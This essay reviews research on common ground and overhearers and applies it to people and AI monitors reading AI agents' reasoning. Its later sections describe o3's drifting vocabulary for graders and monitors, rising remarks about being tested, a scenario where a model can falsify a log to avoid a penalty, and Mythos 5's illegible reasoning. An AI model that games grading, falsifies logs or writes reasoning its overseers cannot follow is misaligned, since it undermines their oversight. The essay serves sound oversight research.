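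The outsiders were much more likely to identify a figure when its description resembled the ones other groups gave. A short name can still be easy to understand if it draws on a resemblance that most people would notice.

In another experiment, Boyce and colleagues chose ten games whose players had developed especially distinctive names. They gave each of 196 people all 72 transcripts from one game, either in their original order or shuffled. Reading them in order multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.2, and having taken part in the original game multiplied the odds by about a further 4.4. If readers of shuffled transcripts were right 60% of the time, for example, reading in order would raise their accuracy to about 77%, and having taken part would raise it to about 94%. The benefit of reading in order shrank in later rounds, but the benefit of having taken part did not.

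Boyce and colleagues point out that the comparison between readers and players isn't controlled. The original players may have tried harder or spent more time on the task. The readers also had help that an overseer usually lacks. The experimenters told them after every choice whether they were right, and they always had 12 pictures to choose from. Someone who meets "penny-shear" in a payroll agent's notes has no list of 12 possible meanings, and nobody tells her whether she has guessed correctly.

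Even so, outsiders can recover a good deal. Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Clark and Edward Schaefer in which pairs tried to hide their meaning from someone listening in. The overhearers could still often work out what the pairs were referring to.

Players in the ordinary tangram games shortened their descriptions because the short versions worked, not to hide anything. Outsiders had trouble understanding them because a short name leaves out whatever the partner already knows. Private vocabulary is a normal product of successful grounding, so strange terms in a model's writing are weak evidence of concealment on their own. They can still keep an overseer from noticing a problem, even if nobody intended that.

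Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that people who overheard two people discussing tangrams identified the figures more accurately than people who overheard one person describing them. Catchpole replicated the result. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* cites follow-up work that traced the benefit to hearing more than one perspective on the same figure. If the matcher says "kite" where the director said "angel", an overhearer has two chances to recognise the figure. By analogy, an overseer might find it easier to follow two agents questioning each other than one agent reasoning alone, provided the agents still write in ordinary language.

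Clark's later work distinguishes between kinds of overhearer. *It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* (2024) explains that bystanders are overhearers the speakers know about, while eavesdroppers listen secretly or later. Speakers who know about a bystander can be clearer or more guarded. Someone reading a log of a model's reasoning text is most like an eavesdropper, but becomes more like a bystander if the model has information about being monitored. The model might then write more clearly for the reader or disclose less.

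### Speakers who cannot check

Overhearers have trouble following because the speaker isn't watching them for signs of confusion, and an addressee can have the same trouble if the speaker has no way to check. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, studied this by having a director explain how to build ten small Lego models of six to eight blocks each. In 28 pairs, the director and builder could talk. In another ten pairs, the director recorded the instructions and the builder used the recording later.

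The recorded instructions worked much less well. Builders got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% when the partners could talk but the director couldn't see the blocks. The share of individual blocks in error rose from 0.8% to 12.5%. Builders paused and rewound the recording 7.7 times per model on average. They took 245 seconds per model, whereas the talking pairs needed 183 seconds for the explanation and the building together.

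Most of the errors seem to have come from the directors' instructions. The number of wrong models ranged from two to all ten, depending on the pair. Clark and Krych gave the worst set of instructions to a second builder, who got nine models wrong. This is only one case, but it suggests that those instructions would have failed with other builders too. The directors could study each model for as long as they wanted before speaking, but without a builder to ask questions, they apparently couldn't tell which parts of their instructions were inadequate.

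Professional writers usually get no immediate feedback either, and readers generally understand them. Clark and Krych suggest that writers learn through training and experience to revise in ways that prevent misunderstanding. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had earlier proposed that writers and broadcasters follow a principle of distant responsibility, in which they try to make sure that their audience should have been able to understand, since they can't establish whether it has. For an agent writing a report, the hard part would be recognising which of its labels are private, much like the judgment that the directors in Clark and Krych's experiment found difficult.

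Pairs worked faster when the director could see the builder's blocks, taking 90 seconds per model instead of 194. In an analysis of one model, the share of time they spent checking a block fell from 21% to 5%. Being able to see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

A builder who holds a blue block over the right spot gives better evidence of understanding than one who says "okay". Likewise, an overseer who tells an agent to "leave March open" gets better evidence by checking whether March is still open than by asking whether the agent understood, because that check doesn't depend on the agent using "open" the way she does. But it only works for instructions whose results she can see, and a term in an agent's reasoning may not correspond to anything visible.

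### Feeling understood without being understood

People often think they have communicated better than they have. In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly gave speakers sentences with two possible meanings and asked them to convey one to a listener. The speakers then guessed which meaning the listener had understood, and they overestimated how often they had succeeded.

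Other participants learned which meaning the speaker intended and then listened in. They did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success, so knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain why speakers did. Keysar and Henly concluded that speakers underestimate how ambiguous their words are and overestimate how well they clarify them.

Listeners can make the same mistake. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Becky Ka Ying Lau, Janet Geipel, Yanting Wu and Keysar had native Mandarin speakers say phrases in Chinese to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers overestimated how well the Americans understood them, even though they knew the Americans didn't speak the language. The Americans also believed they had understood much more than they had.

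This second result is especially relevant to an overseer. The Americans had every reason to know that they lacked the vocabulary, but they still felt they understood because of tone of voice or plausible guesses. An overseer who reads a familiar word such as "settled" has much less warning that they may be misunderstanding it.

Conversation corrects some of these errors, but people miss even large ones. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) repeatedly crossed two unrelated conversations, so that people received replies meant for someone else. Across two experiments, between 27% and 42% of participants didn't notice. These were casual conversations in which little depended on understanding, so participants may have taken the odd replies for a change of subject. An overseer with a specific question would presumably be more alert.

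Some listeners know they haven't understood and hide it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a speaker who uses a term confidently puts the listener under pressure to accept it. Rejecting it may offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent, so she may pretend to understand and hope the meaning becomes clear later. The speaker then takes her "okay" as acceptance and builds on the term. An overseer needn't worry about offending a program, but she may still not want to admit to her colleagues that she can't follow it.

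All of these experiments involved short exchanges between people, most of them strangers, so they do not measure how often professional overseers misjudge their understanding of AI systems. But they weaken the case for relying on the grounding criterion as a safeguard, because two people who share the illusion of understanding will always meet the criterion. This is another reason to test an overseer's grasp of a term on examples.

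### Do people keep track of common ground at all?

Clark argues that people tailor what they say to what their partner knows, and adjust it as the conversation goes on. According to two rival accounts, people usually do something simpler.

Keysar and his colleagues argue that people start from their own point of view and correct it afterwards if they can. In 1996, William Horton and Keysar applied this idea to speakers, asking people to describe shapes to a listener who could see only some of the surrounding objects. Speakers usually avoided relying on objects that the listener couldn't see, but they stopped doing so when they had to hurry. This suggests that taking the listener into account was a later correction and not part of the original plan.

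Listeners show a similar bias. In a 2000 study by Keysar and others, a director asked participants to move objects around a set of shelves, some of which the director couldn't see into. When the director asked for "the small candle", participants often looked first at an even smaller candle on a hidden shelf, and sometimes reached for it, even though they knew the director couldn't see it.

Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell replied in 2003 that the test was unfair because the hidden candle fitted the words "small candle" better than the one the director meant. When they used hidden and visible objects that fitted the description equally well, listeners favoured the visible one from the earliest moments, though the hidden one still attracted some attention. People therefore seem to use common ground early, but other things they can see or know also influence them.

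If Keysar is right, grounding matters more in conversation, because speakers start from their own viewpoint and depend on listeners to point out what is unclear. We then have less reason to trust that text will be clear when readers can't reply. In Clark's account, a writer at a distance is supposed to consider what readers will know, but Horton and Keysar's experiment suggests that people are likely to skip this step under pressure.

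Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed the other rival account in 2004. As Catchpole explains, partners don't normally need a model of each other's knowledge, because each tends to reuse automatically what the other has just said. If one person calls a horizontal line in a maze a "row", the other is likely to do the same. Pickering and Garrod argue that this copying spreads from words to grammar and then to meaning, until both partners understand the situation in much the same way. They think people reason about common ground only when they have the time and attention to spare.

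In support, Catchpole describes a 1994 experiment in which Garrod and Gwyneth Doherty had people play a maze game and change partners between games. Players carried their terms over to each new partner, and most of a group of eight eventually described the maze in the same way, without anyone needing to propose a common scheme. Pairs who stayed together used a wider range of descriptions.

How much people copy each other's language depends on their roles in the conversation. Holly Branigan and colleagues found that people reused a speaker's sentence structures less when they had only been listening in than when the speaker had addressed them. Branigan's team suggests that addressees process what they hear more deeply. If so, an overseer who only reads an agent's text may pick up its vocabulary less readily than one who talks to it.

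In a 2005 experiment, Sarah Haywood, Pickering and Branigan tested both whether speakers copy their partner's wording and whether they avoid ambiguity for the listener's sake. In their task, "Put the penguin in the cup on the star" could refer to a penguin already in a cup or to a penguin that the listener should put in one. Saying "that's in the cup" removed the ambiguity. Speakers were more likely to add "that's" if their partner had just used it, and also if the instruction would otherwise have been ambiguous. The two effects were independent, but copying was more reliable, so consideration for the listener apparently fails more easily.

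The three accounts lead to different advice for an overseer. If Clark is right, she should join the conversation early, while the terms can still be negotiated. Keysar's work gives her reason to distrust both the writer's sense of being clear and her own sense of having understood. If Pickering and Garrod are right, she may start saying "settled" because the agent does, long before she knows what the agent means by it. Pickering and Garrod expect shared words to bring shared meanings, but they base this on conversations between people who already used most words the same way.

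## Experiments that put AI systems in the same tasks

Pickering and Garrod's account, like the others, describes interaction between people. Researchers have since given one or both roles in the matching games to AI systems, usually vision-language models, which can process both images and text.

### A matching game with people and GPT-5.2

The fullest comparison is *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues, including Susan Brennan (2026). Pairs played Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matching game by text chat, with 12 wicker baskets in place of the tangrams. The matcher also saw extra baskets that the director never described, four according to the paper's main text and six according to its appendix. Each pair played four rounds without switching roles.

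Either role could be filled by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The final data cover 89 pairs. People knew their partner might be an AI but did not know whether it was. In the table, overlap is the share of a description's content words that the pair had also used for that basket in the previous round.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy | Words per round | Turns per round | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
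| Person and person | 32 | 80%, rising to over 90% | About a third of the AI pairs' total, then falling by about 75 a round | Falling by about 4 a round | Above 50% |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92%, falling to 77% | 1,355 in the first round, 1,384 in the last | 30 in the first round, 28 in the last | About 60% |
| Person and AI | 22 | Lowest at the start, with no improvement | Highest of all, with no clear fall | Highest of all, falling by about 6 a round | Low |
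| AI and person | 17 | 85%, falling by about 15 points a round | About twice the human pairs' total at the start, with no clear fall | Like the human pairs' at the start, with no fall | Like the human pairs' in round 2, then falling |

Human pairs behaved as Clark and Brennan would predict. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round, with the matcher supplying part of the name. Another pair called a difficult basket "the one we worked hard on last time".

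AI pairs started ahead of the human pairs and finished behind them. Accuracy fell fastest when GPT-5.2 directed a person. Those people could ask about any word before they placed a basket, so grounding theory predicts they would keep up, but they didn't. Being able to ask questions apparently helps only if the partner can make good use of them.

### What went wrong

GPT-5.2 wrote long descriptions and did not shorten them in later rounds. In the fourth round, one AI director was still describing a picnic basket by its shape, its lid, the direction the lid opened and its central strap, although the matcher had placed it correctly every time. AI matchers often repeated the whole description back, where a person would have typed "got it".

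The AI matchers also asked for confirmation whether or not they needed it, partly because the experimenters had instructed them to prepare a question for every basket, even when they saw only one plausible match. The director had to describe one basket per message and wait for a reply, so a round needed at least about 24 turns. AI pairs used 28 to 30, which left them little room to reduce the number. Their word count is therefore better evidence than their turn count that they didn't become more efficient.

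Settled descriptions also changed for no apparent reason. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, it used more and more new words in its descriptions in the last two rounds. When it was the matcher, it could be just as hard to agree on a lasting description with it. One human director called a basket "the front facing rabbit with red eyes", and the AI asked whether it had little feet. The director adopted this detail and by the last round was calling the basket "the front facing rabbit with feet". The AI confirmed the basket but mentioned the red eyes again.

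Some errors had little to do with naming. After the first round, AI directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. When one matcher objected that a basket was already in place, the AI replied "Got it" and assigned the same basket to the current position. Zeng and colleagues say such mistakes contributed to the falling accuracy, but don't separate them from failures to agree on a description. Vocabulary problems therefore account for less than the full 15-point drop per round.

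Matchers sometimes stopped asking the AI director questions. One matcher, trying to tell two similar baskets apart, asked about a band, then about tan rings, then about a zigzag pattern, and eventually placed the right one. In the next round, the director described a different basket with a cat's head, and the matcher just typed "done". Matchers with an AI director rated the improvement in their collaboration 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.9 for matchers in human pairs. An overseer who has had several useless answers may also stop asking, and her silence would look like acceptance.

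### How far the result extends

The main experiment used one model, one kind of object and typed English. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting at "none" so that it would reply at a conversational pace, although its instructions required it to fill in brief notes before each message.

Zeng and colleagues tried other settings with pairs of AI systems, but ran each only once or twice. With reasoning switched on, the steady decline disappeared. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% at every level of reasoning effort, and one misplaced basket lowers accuracy by 8.3 points. They don't count this as evidence of common ground because accuracy didn't rise from round to round, but pairs that start at 92% or 100% have little or no room to improve. At the highest reasoning effort, the descriptions shrank from 663 content words to 327, although the whole conversation stayed long. These runs are too few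 to establish that reasoning solves the problem, but they make it unsafe to generalise from the main result.

*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.5, found that whether pairs shortened their descriptions depended heavily on their instructions. Pairs given only the general principle of being informative but concise were accurate but kept their full descriptions. Pairs explicitly told to shorten and reuse their expressions soon arrived at labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and stayed accurate. The researchers doubt that this reflects anything like human common ground, since the models were following an instruction and had not inferred on their own that their partner now needed less description.

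Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so these accuracy figures should not be applied to the systems in use at the end of 2026. The finding that brevity came from the instructions is more durable. In human pairs, a short name usually means that the partner has accepted a longer one, but a label like "rect picnic" may only mean that somebody asked for short labels.

### Why another experiment found that AI pairs improve

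*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for AI pairs. In each turn, the director sent one description of a tangram from a grid of ten, the matcher chose a figure, and both saw whether the choice was right. The partners swapped roles after every turn and played 50 turns, so each figure came up five times. The AI player was GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting.

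Human pairs improved from 81% to 93%, and their messages shrank from 20 words to 6. AI pairs started at 56% but reached 86% in the second block of ten turns and 99% by the fourth. Pairs of one person and one AI began at 54% and ended at about 70%. Guessing would have given 10%.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement about AI pairs:

- Jones's players learned after every choice whether it was right. Zeng's found out how they had done only after a round of 12 baskets.
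- Jones's matcher chose one figure at a time, while Zeng's players had to keep a sequence of 12 in order, which is where GPT-5.2 often slipped.
- Jones's players took turns directing, so each had to use the names as well as recognise them.
- GPT-5 had some reasoning switched on, and GPT-5.2 had none.
- Jones's AI pairs had far more room to improve, since they began at 56% and Zeng's at 92%.

Reasoning is the only one of these features that Zeng's team varied on its own, and only in a few runs, so it is unclear which feature mattered most. Those runs suggest that reasoning explains part of the disagreement, and the frequent mistakes about order suggest that having to keep a sequence explains some of it too.

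The two studies found similar results on message length. Messages between Jones's AI players barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. Jones and colleagues still count this as forming conventions, because the pairs became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Zeng's team also looks for shorter descriptions, so it reaches a different conclusion about similar behaviour.

The overlap figures can't be compared directly either. Suppose a pair shortens "boxy picnic basket, tall handle" to "picnic basket". Zeng's measure is the share of words in the new description that were also in the old one, which is 2 out of 2, or 100%. Jones's measure divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in both descriptions combined, which gives 2 out of 5, or 40%. A pair that repeats the whole description scores 100% on both, so Jones's measure gives higher scores to pairs that never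 shorten. By the end of the game, the AI pairs scored about twice as high on Jones's measure as the human pairs.

It is also unclear whether the AI pairs formed conventions specific to their partners. Jones and colleagues argue that the pairs must have built their conventions during the game, because two copies of one model would otherwise have understood each other from the start. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) concludes from other games between GPT-5 agents that the agents succeed without forming pacts tied to a particular partner. Both could be right if the models learned which descriptions worked for these pictures without learning anything about their partners. *TRACE* (2026) describes Zhao and Conwell's earlier test of five other models on tangrams, in which human pairs' scores rose from 78% to 96% and AI pairs formed no comparable conventions.

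### Why mixed pairs do badly

Human players mostly described a figure by saying what it looked like, such as an ice skater. These descriptions made up 68% of the total in Jones's human pairs but 5% in AI pairs, where most of the rest listed shapes or combined shapes with a resemblance. When a person paired with an AI proposed a short name, the AI often didn't use it.

The AI directors also made poor use of evidence that a human partner had understood. In every other combination of players, directors were more likely to repeat a description in similar words if it had just succeeded than if it had failed. When an AI directed a person, success made no measurable difference. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the AI's description was a presentation and the person's correct choice was its acceptance.

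In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use resemblances, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages to people became as short as those in human pairs, but accuracy improved only slightly and remained well below that of human pairs. The same instructions worked well between two copies of the model. Jones's team suggests that partners need similar ways of interpreting the pictures before they can build names together. Two copies of one model already share these. This explanation fits Zeng's few runs with different models, in which GPT-5.2 paired with Claude Opus 4.5 had accuracy between 8% and 63%.

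The new instructions also made people more likely to think their partner was human. Only 12% thought so with the ordinary version of GPT-5, compared with 59% with the new instructions, a rate no different from guessing. The model sounded much more like someone who shared their names for things, although it had become only a little better at sharing them. An overseer should therefore be wary of treating an agent's natural, concise style as a sign that she and the agent mean the same thing.

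None of these models drifted into a private shorthand on its own. Extra words take a model very little effort, so it lacks the pressure that makes people abbreviate, unless a developer adds it. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that training can supply some of this pressure, although the trained models still formed fewer conventions than people do.

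### Getting the right answer without common ground

A pair can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had three older models each play 50 games of PhotoBook with copies of themselves. Each player sees a set of photos, and the two players describe their photos to each other to work out which of three photos the partner also has. A pair could score up to 18 points over three rounds, and guessing would earn around 9.

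Human pairs averaged 16.6 points with 338 words and 74 turns. GPT-4.1 came close with 15.0 points, but used 800 words in 15 turns. The humans checked as they went, in short exchanges, while the models produced long descriptions of everything in view.

Players sometimes revealed their guesses during the conversation, and some of GPT-4.1's points came from copying its partner's. Copying helps only when both players need the same answers, which was true in 56 of the 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.10 points more in those rounds, out of a possible 6, while people scored only 0.08 more. When Imai and colleagues told the model not to reveal its guesses, the difference fell to 0.26. The two copies of the model had often agreed without working out which photos they shared. Two AI agents could likewise agree that a job is finished without working out whether it is.

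Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether seeing a partner's work helps. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the other, the worker, had to build it from a set of 24. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

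Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work, as in Clark and Krych's Lego experiment. When the view was hidden, human pairs in earlier studies compensated by talking and checking more, but these pairs made fewer clarifications and repairs, and most of their messages accepted what had already been said. When one person placing pieces asked the AI helper "is that right?", the AI answered that it couldn't see the current progress and went on to the next instruction. People could tell that something was wrong only by looking at the work.

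The pairs also didn't get better with practice. One human helper told the AI to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to give the same correction in the next puzzle. The pairs shared few terms for the pieces, and they shared fewer over time.

When people and the model did converge, the people adopted the model's terms. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers its software used, and people began to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This worked because each number identifies exactly one piece, but people had to remember the numbers or ask for a list. This is a small, harmless case of the person learning the system's vocabulary while the system keeps its own. Poelitz and colleagues caution that the pattern may be particular to GPT-4.1 and their interface.

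### How seldom models check

In ordinary use, chat models have had almost the opposite fault from Zeng's matcher, which asked too often. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took human conversations about emotional support, language teaching and charity donations, cut them off before one of the expert's turns, and had a model write that turn. GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts to ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up or acknowledge what the other person had said. In the emotional support conversations, 3% of the human experts' turns included a request for clarification, and none of the model's did.

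The team traced part of the gap to preference training, which teaches a model to produce replies that people rate highly and which reduced the number of such turns. A plausible reason is that raters comparing two replies side by side prefer one that answers to one that only asks a question. These are old models, but newer ones also learn from ratings.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, a later study by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), analysed logs of real conversations from two AI chat services and a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. In the AI chats, users clarified something in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%, and users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did. The human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so that figure alone doesn't show a fault in the models. But users made more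 corrections and rewordings with AI assistants, in 23% of their turns compared with 7% when the assistant was a person, although the two groups also had different tasks.

A correction or rewording in one turn made another more likely in the next. On one of the AI services, the first turn in the analysis had a 12% chance of containing a correction or rewording. After such a turn, the chance that the next one also contained one was 30%. On the other service, the figures were 8% and 32%. This may be because an uncorrected misunderstanding causes problems in later turns, as grounding theory would suggest. But some requests are hard to express or beyond what the model can do, and those would lead to repeated corrections even if each correction was clear. The logs are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

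Shaikh and colleagues then built a test of 1,740 opening requests from the logs. Some were clear, while others, such as "I need to remove a heart", left out so much that a good assistant would ask a question first. Models from 2024 and early 2025 properly answered 96% of the clear requests, but asked the right kind of question for about 2% of the others. A small open model scored 54% on the whole test with the help of a separate program that predicted when a question was needed and told it to ask. The other models averaged 23%.

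So the models could ask when instructed to, but they lacked a sense of when asking was worthwhile, which the grounding criterion is meant to determine. The chat models behaved as if the criterion was almost always met, while Zeng's matcher, which had different instructions, behaved as if it almost never was.

### AI systems as overhearers

An AI monitor that reads another system's text is also an overhearer. In the closest experiment, reported in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models transcripts of ten pairs of people matching pictures of dogs and baskets. The recordings dated from 2001 and had never been published, so they could not have been in the models' training data. From a set of 13 pictures, the models had to pick the ten that the pair had discussed, in order.

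The human matchers had made no mistakes. The best result for any model was about 76%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash on one round of baskets, and the open models never got above 43%. Schober and Clark's human overhearers who listened from the start got about 80% in the first round and 90% by the fourth, while those who started in the third round got between 68% and 73%. The human overhearers gained from hearing the names develop, but the models showed no consistent gain from having the earlier transcripts in their input.

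The comparison is rough because Schober and Clark used different pictures and their overhearers had to keep pace with the conversation. The models also gave different answers when Wang and colleagues rearranged the pictures, which suggests that they had trouble interpreting the pictures as well as the words. A monitor that reads only text avoids the visual problem. It may also share more habits of expression with the model it monitors than these models shared with two students talking about baskets in 2001. The result is still a reason to test whether a monitor follows terms that develop over a long log, rather than assume it does because the whole log fits in its input.

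### People reading reasoning text they cannot question

In the last group of experiments, people read the reasoning a model wrote before its answer but could not ask questions about it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. The study used school maths problems and two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, so neither the subject nor the vocabulary was difficult.

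To find the dependencies, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again with randomness switched off. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Each reader then saw the text, the later sentence, the model's new version of it, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had caused the change when deleted.

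The 80 readers chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on the question made no significant difference. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the readers agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Readers chose correctly 38% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% of the time on Qwen-3's.

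One question shows why the task was so hard. In the problem, a man runs sprints of 60 metres, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because deleting it made the model start on something else. Most people would look for an earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres. One of the options does, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the number was still in the problem itself.

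Readers who chose the sentence with the number had followed the argument but were wrong about what steered the model's next sentence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about faithfulness than about legibility. Levy and colleagues also had no group of readers who could question the model, so the result can't show how much the readers lost by being overhearers.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by its effect on the final answer rather than on the wording of the next sentence. They stopped the model before a given step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. They then did the same with the step included. The step's importance is A = Q − V, where V is the share of runs that reach the original answer without the step and Q is the share with it.

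In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark, about the setup of the problem, changed nothing. The second, about the position of one point, raised the share from about 52% to 94%, so A was 0.42. The wording of the two remarks does not indicate that one mattered more than the other.

The judges in this study were other AI models, not people. Capable judges did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by measurement noise. Training a judge for the task helped a great deal when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. Often there may be no decisive step. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B used its longer reasoning mode, it was already likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, so the later text could not have added much.

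Readers have other difficulties that come closer to a loss of common ground. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a small user study, people looking for errors in reasoning text said it was too long and repetitive, and that they lost track of how the steps connected when the model corrected itself or jumped ahead. They relied instead on checks outside the text, such as a web search or their own knowledge.

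Readers may also not check very carefully. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust in the reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and those who agreed more found fewer errors. Missing steps were the hardest errors to find because readers assumed the steps were too obvious to mention. People assume the same of a colleague who shares their background, and they are usually right. Someone who reads "swap, rerun" in the payroll agent's notes could likewise assume that the agent checked the new total.

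## Observed drift in the reasoning text of AI models

The readers in Levy and colleagues' study misjudged reasoning text about school maths that was written mostly in everyday words. In some models, the vocabulary of the reasoning text also changes. Developers have described this change in most detail for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which drifted in different ways.

### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

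OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in 2025. That year it published research with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, on training models not to scheme (pursue goals covertly). The researchers found odd words recurring in o3's reasoning text, including "overshadow", "illusions" and "disclaim". They compared each word's frequency with its frequency in web text from 2017, and found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning.

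The ratio can be that large only because "overshadow" is rare elsewhere. If the word hypothetically made up one in every 10 million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate would be 6 words in every 1,000. The odd words were more common when o3 answered hard science questions than when researchers tested it for scheming, so they don't seem to be a code for misbehaviour.

At its worst, o3 wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Other terms are much easier to overlook. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced several of these less obvious terms through a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training.

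A player of a tabletop game metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say a model metagames when it reasons about feedback or monitoring that isn't part of the scenario in front of it. They tested copies of o3 saved at different points in training on five scenarios. In one, the model records values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty.

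Early copies rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later copies used these words more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to someone or something outside the scenario. In the log scenario, "watchers" might mean supervisors in the story or whoever grades the model's answer, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding text. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. They are familiar words, like the payroll agent's "settled", so a reader has no reason to stop and check what they mean.

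The new senses make it harder to measure what a model is thinking about. o3 was given tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, none of which it had trained on. The share of samples in which it remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage. A monitor that searched only for "test" or "evaluation" would miss passages about the "scoreboard" and undercount these remarks.

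Standard terms also became less reliable. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and in one passage it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya had difficulty answering apparently simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training.

Schoen discusses a longer list of words, including "craft", "vantage", "gloom" and "marinade", in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Their meanings shift with context and never become stable. Schoen's best guess is that the words are more like a person's shorthand notes to themselves than deliberate obfuscation.

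### How sure is an inferred meaning?

Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation. When METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it took the model's mentions of Redwood literally. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but wrongly named other organisations, such as Redwood Research, as the evaluator. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think GPT-5 may not have been mistaken, because "Redwood" seems to stand for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

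They infer this from the contexts in which the word appears. Across their five scenarios, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". In one scenario the rate reached about 0.35 per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The uses varied but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Some appeared when the model seemed to be recalling similar tasks, which it may have made up.

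This is good evidence that the word no longer refers only to one organisation, but weaker evidence for any particular translation. "Redwood" could mean the people running a test in one sentence, a type of task in the next, and Redwood Research itself in a third. A firmer test would replace the word with a proposed equivalent, such as "the evaluators", and check whether the model continues in the same way.

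OpenAI's post describes one check that doesn't depend on reading the text. The researchers used steering, which means they pushed the model's internal activity along a direction that separates examples of evaluation from examples of deployment (real use). If the model had relied on that distinction, steering one way should have improved its behaviour and steering the other way should have worsened it. The results were mixed, and in some tests both directions removed the bad behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya took this as support for their view that evaluation versus deployment was the wrong concept for this model. So a reader who translates a drifted term into the nearest familiar category may choose one that the model doesn't use.

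### Invented notation in Claude Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports on tests the company ran before their June release and describes a much more visible kind of drift.

Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand episodes from Mythos 5's training, and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. In a few training tasks, the reasoning became illegible during long episodes, filled with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emoji. The worst cases came from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, in most episodes of this puzzle with long reasoning, the text started out understandable and gradually became incomprehensible.

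In an extreme example that Anthropic published, hyphens join nearly all the words, skull emoji mark dead ends, and the jack of diamonds is called "THE-NEW-CANCER". A reader who knows solitaire can still work out part of it. Labels such as "t2" and "t8" seem to be columns of cards, "dig" seems to mean removing cards to reach one underneath, and a "cell" looks like a spare space for a single card. "FULL" appears after a list of three cards and four skulls appear after a list of four, which suggests that the puzzle has three cells. That would explain the note "chunk-cap-=-1", because in many such games a player with no empty cell can move only one card at a time.

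A reader can get that far because the cards and rules exist independently of the text, so the reader can check guesses against them. Readers have nothing comparable for checking what o3 meant by "watchers".

Mythos 5 typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person, so someone who saw only its replies would see no sign of the earlier style.

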